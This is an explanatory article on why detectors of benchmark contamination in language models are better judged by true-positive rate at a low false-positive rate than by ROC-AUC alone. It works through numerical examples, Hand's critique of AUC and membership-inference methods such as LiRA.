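# Why contamination detectors are judged by true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, and not by ROC-AUC alone

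## What a contamination detector does and how its errors are counted

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, such as exam questions or programming tasks with known solutions, that developers use to measure and compare language models. A benchmark is contaminated if a model's training data includes any of its items. A contamination detector gives each item a score, where a higher score means the item is more likely to have been in the training data, and flags the items that score high enough. Every detector in use misses some items that were in the training data and flags some that were not. Researchers summarize these errors with several different measures, and the choice of measure can change which of two detectors looks better.

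### How contamination arises and what it does to scores

Benchmarks leak easily into training data because most are public. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several routes, including web scrapes that pick up a benchmark's own files, blog posts and solution write-ups that contain its problems, and fine-tuning data (smaller collections used in a later stage of training) with benchmark-like questions. Some developers also add test items on purpose to get a higher score.

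A model that has trained on a question can reproduce the answer without being able to work it out. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, isolated this effect by training small models (34 to 344 million parameters) from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to the maximum. The gains vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, because the models had learned the text of the solutions but no usable mathematics.

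The effect is large in bigger models too. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, analysed 7-billion-parameter models that other researchers had deliberately fine-tuned on test items. The leak raised accuracy on the original wording by about 19 percentage points relative to paraphrases of the same questions. However, when they ranked 47 public models on the paraphrases, the order was almost the same as on the originals (a rank correlation of 0.997), probably because contamination lifts most models by similar amounts. Those models come from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 generation, so the finding may not carry over to newer ones. Even if it does, it only helps with comparing models, because the scores themselves are still inflated.

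*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as OpenAI's two reasons for no longer reporting scores on the benchmark, a set of 500 software-repair tasks from public code repositories. OpenAI had one model probe three others (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) over 15 turns per task. For some tasks, all three reproduced either the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement. OpenAI compared this to students seeing an exam's questions and solutions beforehand.

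### Why outsiders must infer it

Anyone who holds the training data can search it for test items. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's team did this for GPT-3 by looking for runs of 13 words that a test item shared with the training text. This kind of search misses paraphrases, but it requires no guesswork about the model.

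Outsiders rarely have the option. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2024) reports that none of the top ten models on a public leaderboard in October 2024 had a disclosed training set. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly scorecard that covered 13 companies, developers again tended to score poorly on the indicators about data.

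That leaves the model's behaviour on the test items as the only evidence, and how much of it an auditor can observe depends on access. With white-box access, the auditor has the model's weights. With grey-box access, the auditor sees the probabilities the model assigns to pieces of text, but not the weights. With black-box access, the auditor sees only the output text, which is all that most commercial services offer.

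### What detectors measure

The oldest family of scores uses token likelihood. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training raises the probabilities of the tokens that occur in the training text, so the simplest score is the average log-probability of an item's tokens. Its negative is the loss, and a low loss counts as a sign of contamination. However, plain and predictable text has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, tried to address this problem with Min-K%, which averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens, typically the lowest 20%. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words with very low probability under the model, and that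 a text from the training data contains fewer. For an item of ten tokens, the score is the average log-probability of the two least likely. If their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.02, the score is −4.26. If they are 0.2 and 0.3, the score is −1.41, and the item looks more like training data.

A raw probability is still hard to interpret. A token with probability 0.2 may be the model's top choice at that position or far behind another candidate, as Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Min-K%++*. Their version subtracts the model's expected log-probability at that position from the token's log-probability, divides by the standard deviation, and then averages the lowest values.

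Studies disagree about how much signal contamination leaves. Fu and colleagues tested likelihood-based scores on real pretraining data and found that they performed close to random guessing. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that a single copy of the test set in the training data lowered almost every model's loss below the limit they estimated for any amount of clean training. Dilution probably explains part of the difference. Their largest model trained on about 7 billion tokens, so one copy of the 1.4-million-token test set made up roughly one token in 5,000. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, it would make up about one in 700,000.

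Another approach is to show the model part of an item and see whether it completes the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a subset of MATH. The model reproduced the remaining text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% of them correctly, without having seen the full question. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size, completed 3.8% exactly. On a newer benchmark, both models' exact-completion rates fell to zero. This is strong evidence of contamination, but completion tests can produce both false positives and false negatives. Some endings are easy to guess, so a model can complete a problem it has never seen. Given 80% of each problem, Llama3.1-8B exactly completed 3 of the 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, a contest held after the model's release. A model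 may also need many exposures to a text before it can recite it, so the test can easily miss an item that appeared only once in training.

The newest kind of score measures how added context changes a model's predictions. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, measure an item's average log-probability with and without one or more other items from the same benchmark in front of it. The extra examples usually help with unseen material, since they show the model its style and format. They add little for memorised material and can disrupt recall, so confidence often falls. The size of the fall can serve as the item's score. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, built a version for black-box access that records only whether the added context changes the model's top prediction for a token. It did well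 on open models with known training data, but was unreliable on the closed commercial models Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the text.

### Single items and whole datasets

Membership inference is the task of deciding whether a given example was in a model's training data. Researchers first studied it as a privacy attack, because someone who can tell that a hospital's model was trained on a particular patient's record has learnt something about that patient. A contamination detector that flags single benchmark items performs the same task for a different purpose.

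An auditor may instead want a verdict on the benchmark as a whole. Fu and colleagues define a dataset as fully contaminated if the model saw every item in it, and as partially contaminated if the model saw at least one. One leaked question in a thousand is therefore enough for partial contamination, though it would hardly change the model's score. With verdicts on single items, the auditor can drop the flagged items and recompute the score on the rest. A verdict on the whole dataset doesn't allow this, but it is often easier to reach because weak evidence from many items can add up. Zawalski and colleagues, for example, score a dataset by the share of its items on which added context lowers the model's confidence.

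### Counting the errors

Researchers measure a detector's errors by running it on items they already know to be contaminated or clean. Suppose five contaminated items score 9, 7, 6, 4 and 2, and five clean items score 8, 5, 3, 1 and 0. The detector does better than chance on these items but is far from perfect, since one clean item outscores four of the contaminated ones.

To decide which items to flag from their scores, the auditor has to set a threshold. The detector flags items that score above it as contaminated. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of contaminated items that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean items that it flags. In this example, there are five contaminated items and five clean ones. With the threshold at 5, the detector flags the items that scored 9, 8, 7 and 6. Three of them are contaminated, so the TPR is 3/5, or 60%.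 The item that scored 8 is clean, so the FPR is 1/5, or 20%.

Lowering the threshold catches more contaminated items and sooner or later flags more clean ones:

| Threshold | Scores of flagged items | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | 20% | 0% |
| 5 | 9, 8, 7, 6 | 60% | 20% |
| 3 | 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 | 80% | 40% |
| 1 | 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 100% | 60% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots all such pairs, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis. It starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the detector flags nothing, and ends in the top right corner, where the detector flags everything. As the threshold falls, the curve steps up by 20 percentage points at each contaminated item's score and right by the same amount at each clean item's score. A detector with random scores would, on average, follow the diagonal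 between the two corners.

The area under this curve, or AUC, summarizes the whole plot in one number. In the example, the area consists of five columns, each 0.2 wide, with heights of 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 1 and 1, so the AUC is 0.2 × 3.6 = 0.72.

We can also compute the AUC without drawing the curve, by pairing each contaminated item with each clean one and finding the share of the 25 pairs in which the contaminated item has the higher score. The contaminated item with a score of 9 is higher in all five of its pairs, those with 7 and 6 are higher in four each, the one with 4 is higher in three, and the one with 2 is higher in two. The total is 18 out of 25, again 0.72. The two methods must agree, because the height of each column is the share of contaminated items that outscore one particular clean item. The AUC is therefore the chance that a random contaminated item outscores a random clean one.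 Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

An AUC of 0.72 is also realistic. Shi and colleagues reported it as the average for Min-K% across five models, on a test that used old Wikipedia articles as training data and recent ones as clean text. Zawalski and colleagues reported an AUC of 99.9%, but their method was ranking whole datasets, so the figure doesn't measure how well it would pick out single items.

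To use a detector, an auditor must choose a threshold. That threshold, with the FPR and TPR it produces, is the detector's operating point. Shi and colleagues first compared methods by AUC, which requires no threshold. They then needed one to estimate how much of each of 100 copyrighted books GPT-3 had trained on, and they chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on 10,000 passages from other books. A different threshold would have produced different estimates from the same scores.

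The auditor in the ten-item example faces a similar choice. An auditor who accepts no false accusations can catch 20% of the contaminated items, while one who accepts an FPR of 20% can catch 60%. The detector's AUC is 0.72 in both cases because it doesn't depend on the threshold. Research papers often report the AUC alongside the TPR at a low FPR, such as 5%, and leave readers to decide how much weight to give each.

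## What the area under the ROC curve averages over

The ten-item detector's AUC of 0.72 is an average of TPRs that range from 20% to 100% depending on the threshold. How well the AUC summarizes the detector depends on how much weight it gives to the thresholds an auditor would use.

### The mean true-positive rate

In the ten-item example, the AUC is the unweighted mean of five TPRs, each measured with a different clean item's score as the threshold.

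The same holds for any detector. Pick a clean item at random and use its score as the threshold. The chance that a random contaminated item scores higher is the TPR at that threshold. The FPR at that threshold is the share of clean items that score higher still. Since we picked the clean item at random, its rank among the clean items is equally likely to be anything from first to last, so the FPR is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Averaging over all possible picks gives

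AUC = P(contaminated item outscores clean item) = ∫₀¹ TPR(u) du,

where TPR(u) is the TPR at an FPR of u. (If two items tie, the pair counts as half a win.) The chance of ranking a random pair correctly and the mean TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 1 are therefore the same number.

Neither reading of the AUC describes what an auditor does. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) list thirteen interpretations of the AUC and find fault with all of them. They write that the pairwise reading makes sense in psychology experiments, where the experimenter guarantees that each pair contains one positive and one negative case. Benchmark items come with no such guarantee. In the theory of statistical tests, the FPR is a test's size and the TPR is its power, so under the mean-TPR reading the AUC is the average power over all sizes. But a tester is supposed to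 choose one operating point, and the average includes tests that nobody would run. Half of the AUC's weight falls on FPRs above 50%, where the detector flags most of the clean items.

### How little the first percent counts

A TPR cannot exceed 1, so the FPRs from 0 to 1% can add at most 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 to the AUC. A detector that has a TPR of 0 throughout that range can still have an AUC of 0.99.

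Suppose we have 100 contaminated and 100 clean items. One detector gives its highest score to a clean item, perhaps a very predictable piece of text, and ranks all 100 contaminated items above the other 99 clean ones. It ranks the contaminated item higher in 9,900 of the 10,000 pairs of one contaminated and one clean item, so its AUC is 0.99. A second detector ranks 99 contaminated items above all the clean ones and the last contaminated item below them. Its AUC is also 0.99. If the auditor accepts no false positives, the first detector catches none of the contaminated items and the second catches 99% of them.

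*A Survey on Detection of LLMs-Generated Content* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) also reports that two detectors of AI-written text, each with an AUC of 0.99, may differ substantially in quality for their users. This problem is worse where the tolerable FPR is smaller. Antivirus specialists told Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (*Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?*, 2023) that their products can tolerate an FPR of about 1 in 10,000 at most. All the thresholds that such a product could use contribute no more than 0.0001 to its AUC.

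### What one point on the curve implies for the area

We can also ask how much a single operating point tells us about the AUC. Suppose the ROC curve passes through an FPR of f and a TPR of t. The curve never falls as the FPR rises. To the right of f, the TPR is therefore at least t, and in the worst case it is 0 everywhere to the left, which leaves an area of t(1 − f). In the best case, the TPR is already t from the start and jumps to 1 immediately after f. The area is then tf + (1 − f), so

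t(1 − f) ≤ AUC ≤ 1 − f(1 − t).

For the ten-item detector, the point with an FPR of 20% and a TPR of 60% limits the AUC to between 0.48 and 0.92. The actual AUC is 0.72, about halfway between those limits.

We can raise the lower limit if the curve is concave, meaning that it gets less steep (or at least no steeper) as the FPR rises. This is the case when a higher score always means a higher probability of contamination. A concave curve lies on or above the straight lines that connect (0, 0) to (f, t) and (f, t) to (1, 1). The area under those two lines is tf/2 + (1 − f)(1 + t)/2, which simplifies to

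AUC ≥ (1 + t − f)/2.

The same limits also bound the TPR at 1% FPR for a published AUC. An AUC of 0.80 is compatible with any TPR from 0 to about 81%, or from 2.5% to 61% if the curve is concave. The 2.5% comes from a curve that rises in a straight line to a TPR of 100% at 40% FPR and then stays flat. Without concavity, an AUC of 0.99 or less doesn't guarantee any TPR above 0 at 1% FPR. The guaranteed minimum rises quickly as the AUC exceeds 0.99, reaching 90% at an AUC of 0.999.

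### Three detectors with an AUC of 0.80

Limits of this kind describe extreme curves, but realistic detectors with the same AUC can also be very different, as three hypothetical detectors with bell-shaped score distributions show.

For each of them, the scores of clean items follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of contaminated items follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Write Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The difference between a random contaminated score and a random clean score is again normal, with mean m and variance 1 + s². The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

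AUC = Φ(m / √(1 + s²)).

For the TPR, let z be the threshold that gives the desired FPR. At 1% FPR, z is 2.326, because 1% of clean items score above that. The share of contaminated items above z is

TPR = Φ((m − z) / s).

Detector A, with m = 1.190 and s = 1, has an AUC of Φ(1.190/1.414) = Φ(0.84) = 0.80 and a TPR at 1% FPR of Φ(−1.136) = 12.8%. For detectors B and C, I chose different means and spreads that give the same AUC.

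| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of contaminated scores (m) | 1.190 | 0.941 | 1.882 |
| Standard deviation (s) | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 2.9% | below 0.1% | 27.3% |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 12.8% | 0.3% | 41.2% |
| TPR at 5% FPR | 32.5% | 8.0% | 54.7% |
| TPR at 10% FPR | 46.4% | 24.8% | 61.8% |
| TPR at 50% FPR | 88.3% | 97.0% | 82.7% |

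At 1% FPR, detector C catches more than three times as many contaminated items as A and over a hundred times as many as B. B catches 0.3% of the contaminated items, less than the 1% that random flagging would catch, so a flag from B is evidence that the item is clean. This remains true up to an FPR of 3%.

The difference lies in the upper tail of the contaminated scores. An item must score above 2.326 to be flagged at 1% FPR. In detector C, that threshold is only 0.22 standard deviations above the contaminated mean, so a large share of contaminated items exceed it. In B, the contaminated scores cluster tightly around 0.941 and the threshold is 2.77 standard deviations above that mean, so almost none exceed it, even though the typical contaminated item scores higher than 83% of clean items.

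C's scores for contaminated items have a lower tail as long as the upper one. About 17% of its contaminated items score below the average clean item, compared with 3% for B, so B overtakes C at an FPR of about 27% and catches 97% of contaminated items at 50% FPR. Swapping the roles of contaminated and clean items and reversing the direction of the scores turns B into C, which makes their ROC curves exact mirror images. Mirroring a curve this way doesn't change the area under it, so B and C have the same AUC even though C is better at flagging contaminated items with few false positives and B is better at clearing items.

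Either shape is plausible. If a leak exposed a model to some items hundreds of times and to others only once, their scores would spread out as in C, because repetition makes memorisation much stronger. If every item leaked once and training raised all their scores by a similar small amount, the distribution would have no long upper tail, and the detector would look more like A or B.

These large differences have little effect on AUC. Detector C's TPR is at most 41.2% at FPRs up to 1%, so this range contributes less than 0.0042 to its AUC. A competitor that caught nothing in that range could match Detector C's AUC with a TPR less than half a percentage point higher at all other FPRs.

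A low AUC can also mislead, because a detector with an AUC near 0.5 may still be useful at a strict threshold. If a detector's contaminated scores have the same mean as the clean ones (m = 0) but twice the spread (s = 2), its AUC is Φ(0) = 0.5, the value for random scores. But its TPR at 1% FPR is 12.2%, almost the same as that of detector A.

### The case for using the AUC anyway

The AUC has several advantages. It doesn't require anyone to choose a threshold or decide how much each kind of error matters, so two researchers with the same scores will report the same number. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, lists this objectivity among its merits, although the paper then criticizes the measure. The AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, so it is easy to compare a detector that outputs log-probabilities with one that outputs the share of a text the model completed.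 And a researcher who develops a detector often can't know who will use it or how serious false accusations will be for them. According to Škvára and colleagues, the typical argument for the AUC is that it summarizes all the possible conditions of use when the actual ones are unknown.

The AUC detects small improvements that shift all the contaminated scores upwards more reliably than the TPR at 1% FPR does, because it is less affected by noise. The AUC uses every item in the test set, while the TPR at 1% FPR depends heavily on the few highest clean scores. With 500 contaminated and 500 clean items, about five clean items determine the threshold. For detector A, a rough calculation gives a standard error of 0.014 for the AUC of 0.80, and about 4 percentage points for the TPR of 12.8% at 1% FPR. Raising m from 1.190 to 1.290 increases the AUC by 0.019, or 1.4 standard errors, but it increases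 the TPR at 1% FPR by 2.2 percentage points, or about 0.6 standard errors.

AUC is a safe measure when a detector improves without changing the shape of the distribution, because its TPR is then higher at every FPR. When one ROC curve lies above another everywhere, AUC and the TPR at any fixed FPR rank the two detectors the same way. They can disagree when the curves cross. Hand expects crossing to be common, since researchers usually compare methods of similar quality, and cites a 1998 comparison by Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi in which one classifier dominated all others on only one of ten datasets.

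When ROC curves cross, the lower noise of AUC is of little help in comparing detectors. Detectors A and C have equal AUCs, so no amount of data will separate them on that measure. TPR at 1% FPR is noisier, but on it the two detectors differ by 28 percentage points, about five standard errors with the same 500 items of each kind.

The claim that the AUC assumes nothing about the threshold doesn't hold up either. It assumes that all FPRs matter equally, and this is a choice like any other. Škvára and colleagues propose a variant that weights each FPR by 1/FPR, so that the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 10% to 100%. If we average the TPRs with these weights between 0.1% and 100% FPR, detector C gets 0.54, A gets 0.36 and B gets 0.27. This average needs no threshold or error costs either, and it separates three detectors that the AUC ties. (Partial AUC, which covers only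 a limited range of FPRs, is another option.)

The AUC has an advantage over measures such as accuracy because it doesn't depend on prevalence, the share of items that are contaminated. The TPR at a fixed FPR has the same advantage, since the TPR is computed only from contaminated items and the FPR only from clean ones.

### Hand's objection

Hand's criticism is more fundamental than the problem of crossing curves. He examines what one must assume about the relative severity of false positives and false negatives for the AUC to be the right measure.

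Let π be the prevalence, the share of the audited items that are contaminated. Let k be the cost of a false alarm as a share of the cost of one false alarm plus one miss. If a false alarm is nine times as costly as a miss, k is 0.9. The average loss per item at a given threshold is then

(1 − k) × π × (1 − TPR) + k × (1 − π) × FPR.

An auditor who knows k can pick the threshold that minimizes this loss. For an item with probability p of being contaminated, the expected loss is k(1 − p) if the auditor flags it and (1 − k)p if not. The two are equal at p = k, so the auditor minimizes the loss by flagging only items whose scores imply a probability of contamination above k, which is 90% in the example.

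An auditor who doesn't know k can consider a range of values, find the minimum loss for each, and average these losses with weights that reflect how plausible each value is. Hand proved that one particular set of weights produces the AUC. If the weight on each k equals the share of all audited items whose scores imply a contamination probability of k, the average minimum loss is

2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC).

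A higher AUC then means a lower average loss. The problem with using this to justify AUC is that the weights in the average depend on the detector's own scores, so they differ from one detector to another.

At 50% prevalence, the implied weight on cases where a false alarm is at least nine times as bad as a miss is about 6% for detector A, zero for B and 20% for C. The weight for B is zero because its TPR is never more than 2.9 times its FPR, so an auditor using B does best to flag nothing if a false alarm is more than 2.9 times as bad as a miss. For B and C, a higher score doesn't always mean a higher probability of contamination, so their figures follow Hand's remedy, which replaces the ROC curve with the lowest concave curve that lies nowhere below it. This raises the area slightly above 0.80.

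Hand calls this incoherent, because how bad it is to accuse a clean item, compared with missing a contaminated one, depends on the problem and not on which detector the auditor uses. Hand likens comparing detectors by AUC to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then comparing the two numbers.

Hand proposed the H measure as an alternative. It averages the same minimum loss, but uses one fixed set of weights for all detectors and rescales the result so that 0 means no separation and 1 means perfect classification. The default weights peak where the two errors are equally serious. On a small set of bank customer records, two simple classifiers had AUCs of 0.567 and 0.591 but H values of 0.038 and 0.035, so the two measures ranked them in opposite orders.

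The H measure solves the problem of inconsistent weights, but it doesn't automatically favour detectors that work at a low FPR. B and C have the same H value at 50% prevalence, because they are mirror images and the default weights treat the two errors alike. *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2021) recommends a later default, which peaks where errors on the rarer class are more serious. If 10% of a benchmark's items are contaminated, it peaks where a miss is nine times as serious as a false alarm. This suits fraud detection, the paper's example, but a 1% limit on false positives reflects the opposite priority. An auditor with that priority would have to supply different weights to use the H measure.

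### The reply, and what remains of the dispute

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, accept Hand's algebra but reject his assumption that the user always picks the best threshold for the given costs. They consider this too optimistic because many users don't know how to find that threshold, and the best threshold on one dataset may not be the best on the next.

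They drop the assumption and let the costs and the threshold vary independently. All values of k between 0 and 1 are equally likely. For the threshold, they pick a random item from the dataset and use its score. With equal numbers of contaminated and clean items, the expected loss on a scale from 0 to 1 is

(1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4.

The cost weights are now the same for every detector, so the inconsistency Hand identified disappears. The AUC measures how well a detector performs for someone who sets the threshold without regard to costs.

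The formula also shows how strangely this user sets the threshold. At an AUC of 0.80, the expected loss is 0.35, which in this setting means that the user mislabels 35% of the items on average. Even with a perfect detector, the user would mislabel 25%, because a random item's score is usually a bad threshold.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate...*, concede that the AUC is coherent when the threshold depends on how many items the user wants to flag. Medical screening can work like this, if a clinic can follow up only a certain share of patients. But they still find the AUC inappropriate, because it implies that the user is as likely to want to flag almost everyone as almost no one. In the 2021 paper, their example is a disease that affects about one person in two million, for which nobody would want to flag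 90% of the population. They add that people who use the AUC make this assumption without realising it.

The two sides agree on the mathematics but differ on how people choose thresholds. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) advise choosing the threshold by a method that fits what is known about the conditions of use, then comparing the expected losses. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't favour the AUC for a contamination audit, because an auditor who will tolerate false flags on at most 1% of clean items has already ruled out nearly all the thresholds that Flach and colleagues average over. Hand and Anagnostopoulos likewise recommend aggregate measures such as the AUC only when the user can't specify the threshold in advance.

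Hand's objection also applies, in a weaker form, to the TPR at a fixed FPR. At 50% prevalence, a threshold at 1% FPR minimizes the loss for detector A if a false alarm counts 7.8 times as much as a miss. For C the ratio is 7.3, and for B no ratio makes that threshold the best choice. Fixing the FPR across detectors therefore doesn't fix the ratio, and Hand shows that, except in special cases, one can't fix both. Hand would fix the ratio, but an auditor may have a reason to fix the FPR instead, such as a promise to wrongly flag no more than 1% of clean items. Such a limit doesn't depend on the detector, so it is the same for every detector being compared.

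## The case for fixing a low false-positive rate, and the measured differences

An auditor who promises to wrongly flag no more than 1% of clean items still has to decide which items to flag. Statisticians solved the general problem in 1933. Privacy researchers applied that solution to membership inference much later, after finding that popular methods with good average scores couldn't confidently identify anyone. Language-model researchers then adopted their measure, the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, though not all of the reasons for using it apply to benchmarks.

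### The best rule for a given false-positive rate

Suppose a model recites the rest of an item exactly for 10% of contaminated items and 0.5% of clean ones. For another 50% of contaminated items and 25% of clean ones, it recites nothing but has a low loss. An auditor who may flag at most 0.5% of clean items can flag every recited item and catch 10% of the contaminated ones. If the auditor instead flagged a random one in 50 of the unrecited low-loss items, the FPR would still be 0.5%, but the TPR would be only 1%.

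Recitation is better evidence because it is 20 times as common among contaminated items as among clean ones, while a low loss is only twice as common. These numbers are likelihood ratios. For any evidence x about an item, the likelihood ratio is

Λ(x) = P(x | contaminated) / P(x | clean).

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that if a rule flags the items whose likelihood ratio exceeds some cutoff k, no other rule with the same or a lower FPR has a higher TPR. This result is called the Neyman-Pearson lemma.

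To see why it holds, compare the likelihood-ratio rule with any rival whose FPR is no higher. The items that only the likelihood-ratio rule flags all have ratios above k, so they add more than k points of TPR for each point of FPR. The items that only the rival flags have ratios of at most k, so they add at most k points of TPR for each point of FPR. Subtracting one from the other gives

TPR(likelihood ratio) − TPR(rival) ≥ k × [FPR(likelihood ratio) − FPR(rival)] ≥ 0.

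The lemma is a reason to compare TPRs at a fixed FPR, but not a reason to choose a low FPR over a high one. A detector that computed the exact likelihood ratio would have the highest possible TPR at every FPR, and therefore the highest AUC, so it would rank first by any of these measures. The choice of measure matters in practice because nobody knows the two probabilities in the ratio for a real model. Detectors only approximate the ratio, and an approximation can be good for some scores and bad for others. Detector B is an extreme case, since it would catch 3.6% of contaminated items at 1% FPR, instead of 0.3%, if the auditor flagged a narrow band of scores around 1.25 rather than the highest scores.

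### The argument from privacy research

The reason to care about low FPRs in particular comes from practice. Antivirus software, for example, needs a very low FPR because almost all the files it checks are harmless. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, note that many areas of computer security design their methods around low FPRs, and they argue that membership inference should do the same. (Privacy researchers call a detector an attack.)

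Most earlier papers had reported balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct guesses on a test set with equal numbers of training examples and unseen ones. This measure counts false positives and misses equally, but for many attackers a false positive is worse. For example, an attacker may use membership inference to collect real training data from the text that a model generates. A miss leaves one piece of training data out of the collection, while a false positive adds invented text that makes the whole collection less useful.

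Carlini and colleagues also argue that an average is the wrong way to measure privacy. They compare two hypothetical attacks. The first is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for everyone else, so its balanced accuracy is 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 50.05%. The second is right 50.05% of the time for any user. The two attacks have the same balanced accuracy even though the first completely exposes some people and the second reveals almost nothing about anyone.

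The selective attack also has a low AUC. Carlini and colleagues give it as about 51%, which seems to be a slip. If the attack identifies 0.1% of the training examples, it ranks those above every unseen example and ranks the rest above an unseen example half the time, so the AUC is also 50.05%. An AUC of 51% would require identifying 2% of the training examples. The correct figure strengthens their case because it is even closer to the 50% expected from random guessing.

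Their last objection to the AUC is that it includes FPRs above 50%, where no attacker would operate. They also decided against measuring precision because it depends on the prevalence of training examples, which an attacker often doesn't know.

They recommend plotting the ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which make the low FPRs visible, and optionally reporting the TPR at a fixed FPR such as 0.1% or 0.001%. The selective attack shows why the plot is useful. At 0.001% FPR, its TPR is 0.101%, about a hundred times what random flagging would achieve. At 0.1% FPR, its TPR is 0.2%, only twice the random rate. At the 1% FPR common in work on language models, its TPR would be 1.1%, and hardly anyone would notice that the attack is perfect for some users. If the fixed FPR is much higher than the share of examples the attack can identify, it can therefore hide the kind of attack that motivated the measure.

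### Why a low loss can be weak evidence

Carlini and colleagues tested the simplest real attack, which flags an example if the model's loss on it is low. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and held out another 25,000. The attack's balanced accuracy was 60%, but among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where it should be most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. At 0.1% FPR its TPR was 0%, and it did no better than random flagging at any FPR below 20%.

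The attack correctly predicted that the 1% of images with the highest losses were all unseen. Like detector B, it is good at identifying unseen examples but useless for identifying training examples. This is probably because a model rarely has a high loss on an image from its training data, but can have a low loss on an easy image it has never seen. The same problem occurs with short and simple texts, and *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (Zare Zade, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) attributes many of the false positives of language-model detectors to such texts.

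To solve this problem, Carlini and colleagues developed the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which applies the Neyman-Pearson lemma to each example separately. The attacker first trains many "shadow models" that imitate the target, half with the example in their training data and half without it. For each shadow model, the attacker records the probability p it assigns to the correct label and converts it to log(p/(1 − p)), because these values roughly follow a normal distribution. The attacker then fits one normal distribution to the values from models trained on the example and another to the values from the others. The score is the ratio of the two densities at the target model's value.

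Suppose the target gives the correct label a probability of 99.3%, which converts to a value of 5. For an easy picture, the shadow models might average 7 with the picture in their training data and 6 without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The likelihood ratio is then 0.22, so the high confidence is evidence that the target did not train on the picture. For a hard picture, the averages might be 5 and 0, with the same standard deviation. The ratio is then about 270,000, which is very strong evidence that the target trained on it. An attack with a single loss threshold would treat the two pictures the same way.

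Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with earlier attacks, including one by Long and colleagues that makes confident guesses only about unusual examples. They used CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories:

| Attack | CIFAR-10: balanced accuracy | CIFAR-10: TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100: balanced accuracy | CIFAR-100: TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
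| Long and colleagues | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

The attack by Long and colleagues is a real counterpart of the selective attack. It considered only the 10% of images least like any others, so its average accuracy had to be low. On CIFAR-100, the loss threshold has a balanced accuracy more than 23 percentage points higher than that attack's, but it identifies no training images at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

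The two measures agree that LiRA is the best of the three. They also agree that the loss threshold performed at chance on WikiText-103, the only text dataset in the comparison, with a balanced accuracy of 50.0% and a TPR of 0.1% at 0.1% FPR. So the disagreement between the measures on images doesn't guarantee that they will disagree on text.

### Which reasons apply to benchmarks

The argument that a false positive does more harm than a miss applies to a benchmark audit if a flag leads to a public accusation. It is weaker if the auditor only removes the flagged questions and recomputes the score, because a false positive then removes one usable question, while a miss leaves a leaked question in the score.

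The preference for a few confident identifications over weak average performance comes from privacy. Exposing a patient's record harms that patient even if the hospital protected everyone else's. But a leaked test question matters mainly through its effect on the benchmark's score. If all 1,000 questions of a benchmark leaked and a detector identified one of them with certainty, removing that question would change the score by at most about 0.1 percentage points. The auditor would have to find most of the leaked questions to correct the score.

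Identifying a few leaked tasks with certainty does matter if the auditor wants to show that a leak happened at all. For example, part of OpenAI's evidence about SWE-bench Verified was that models reproduced exact fixes or details for some tasks. One such case can be convincing without any estimate of how many other tasks leaked.

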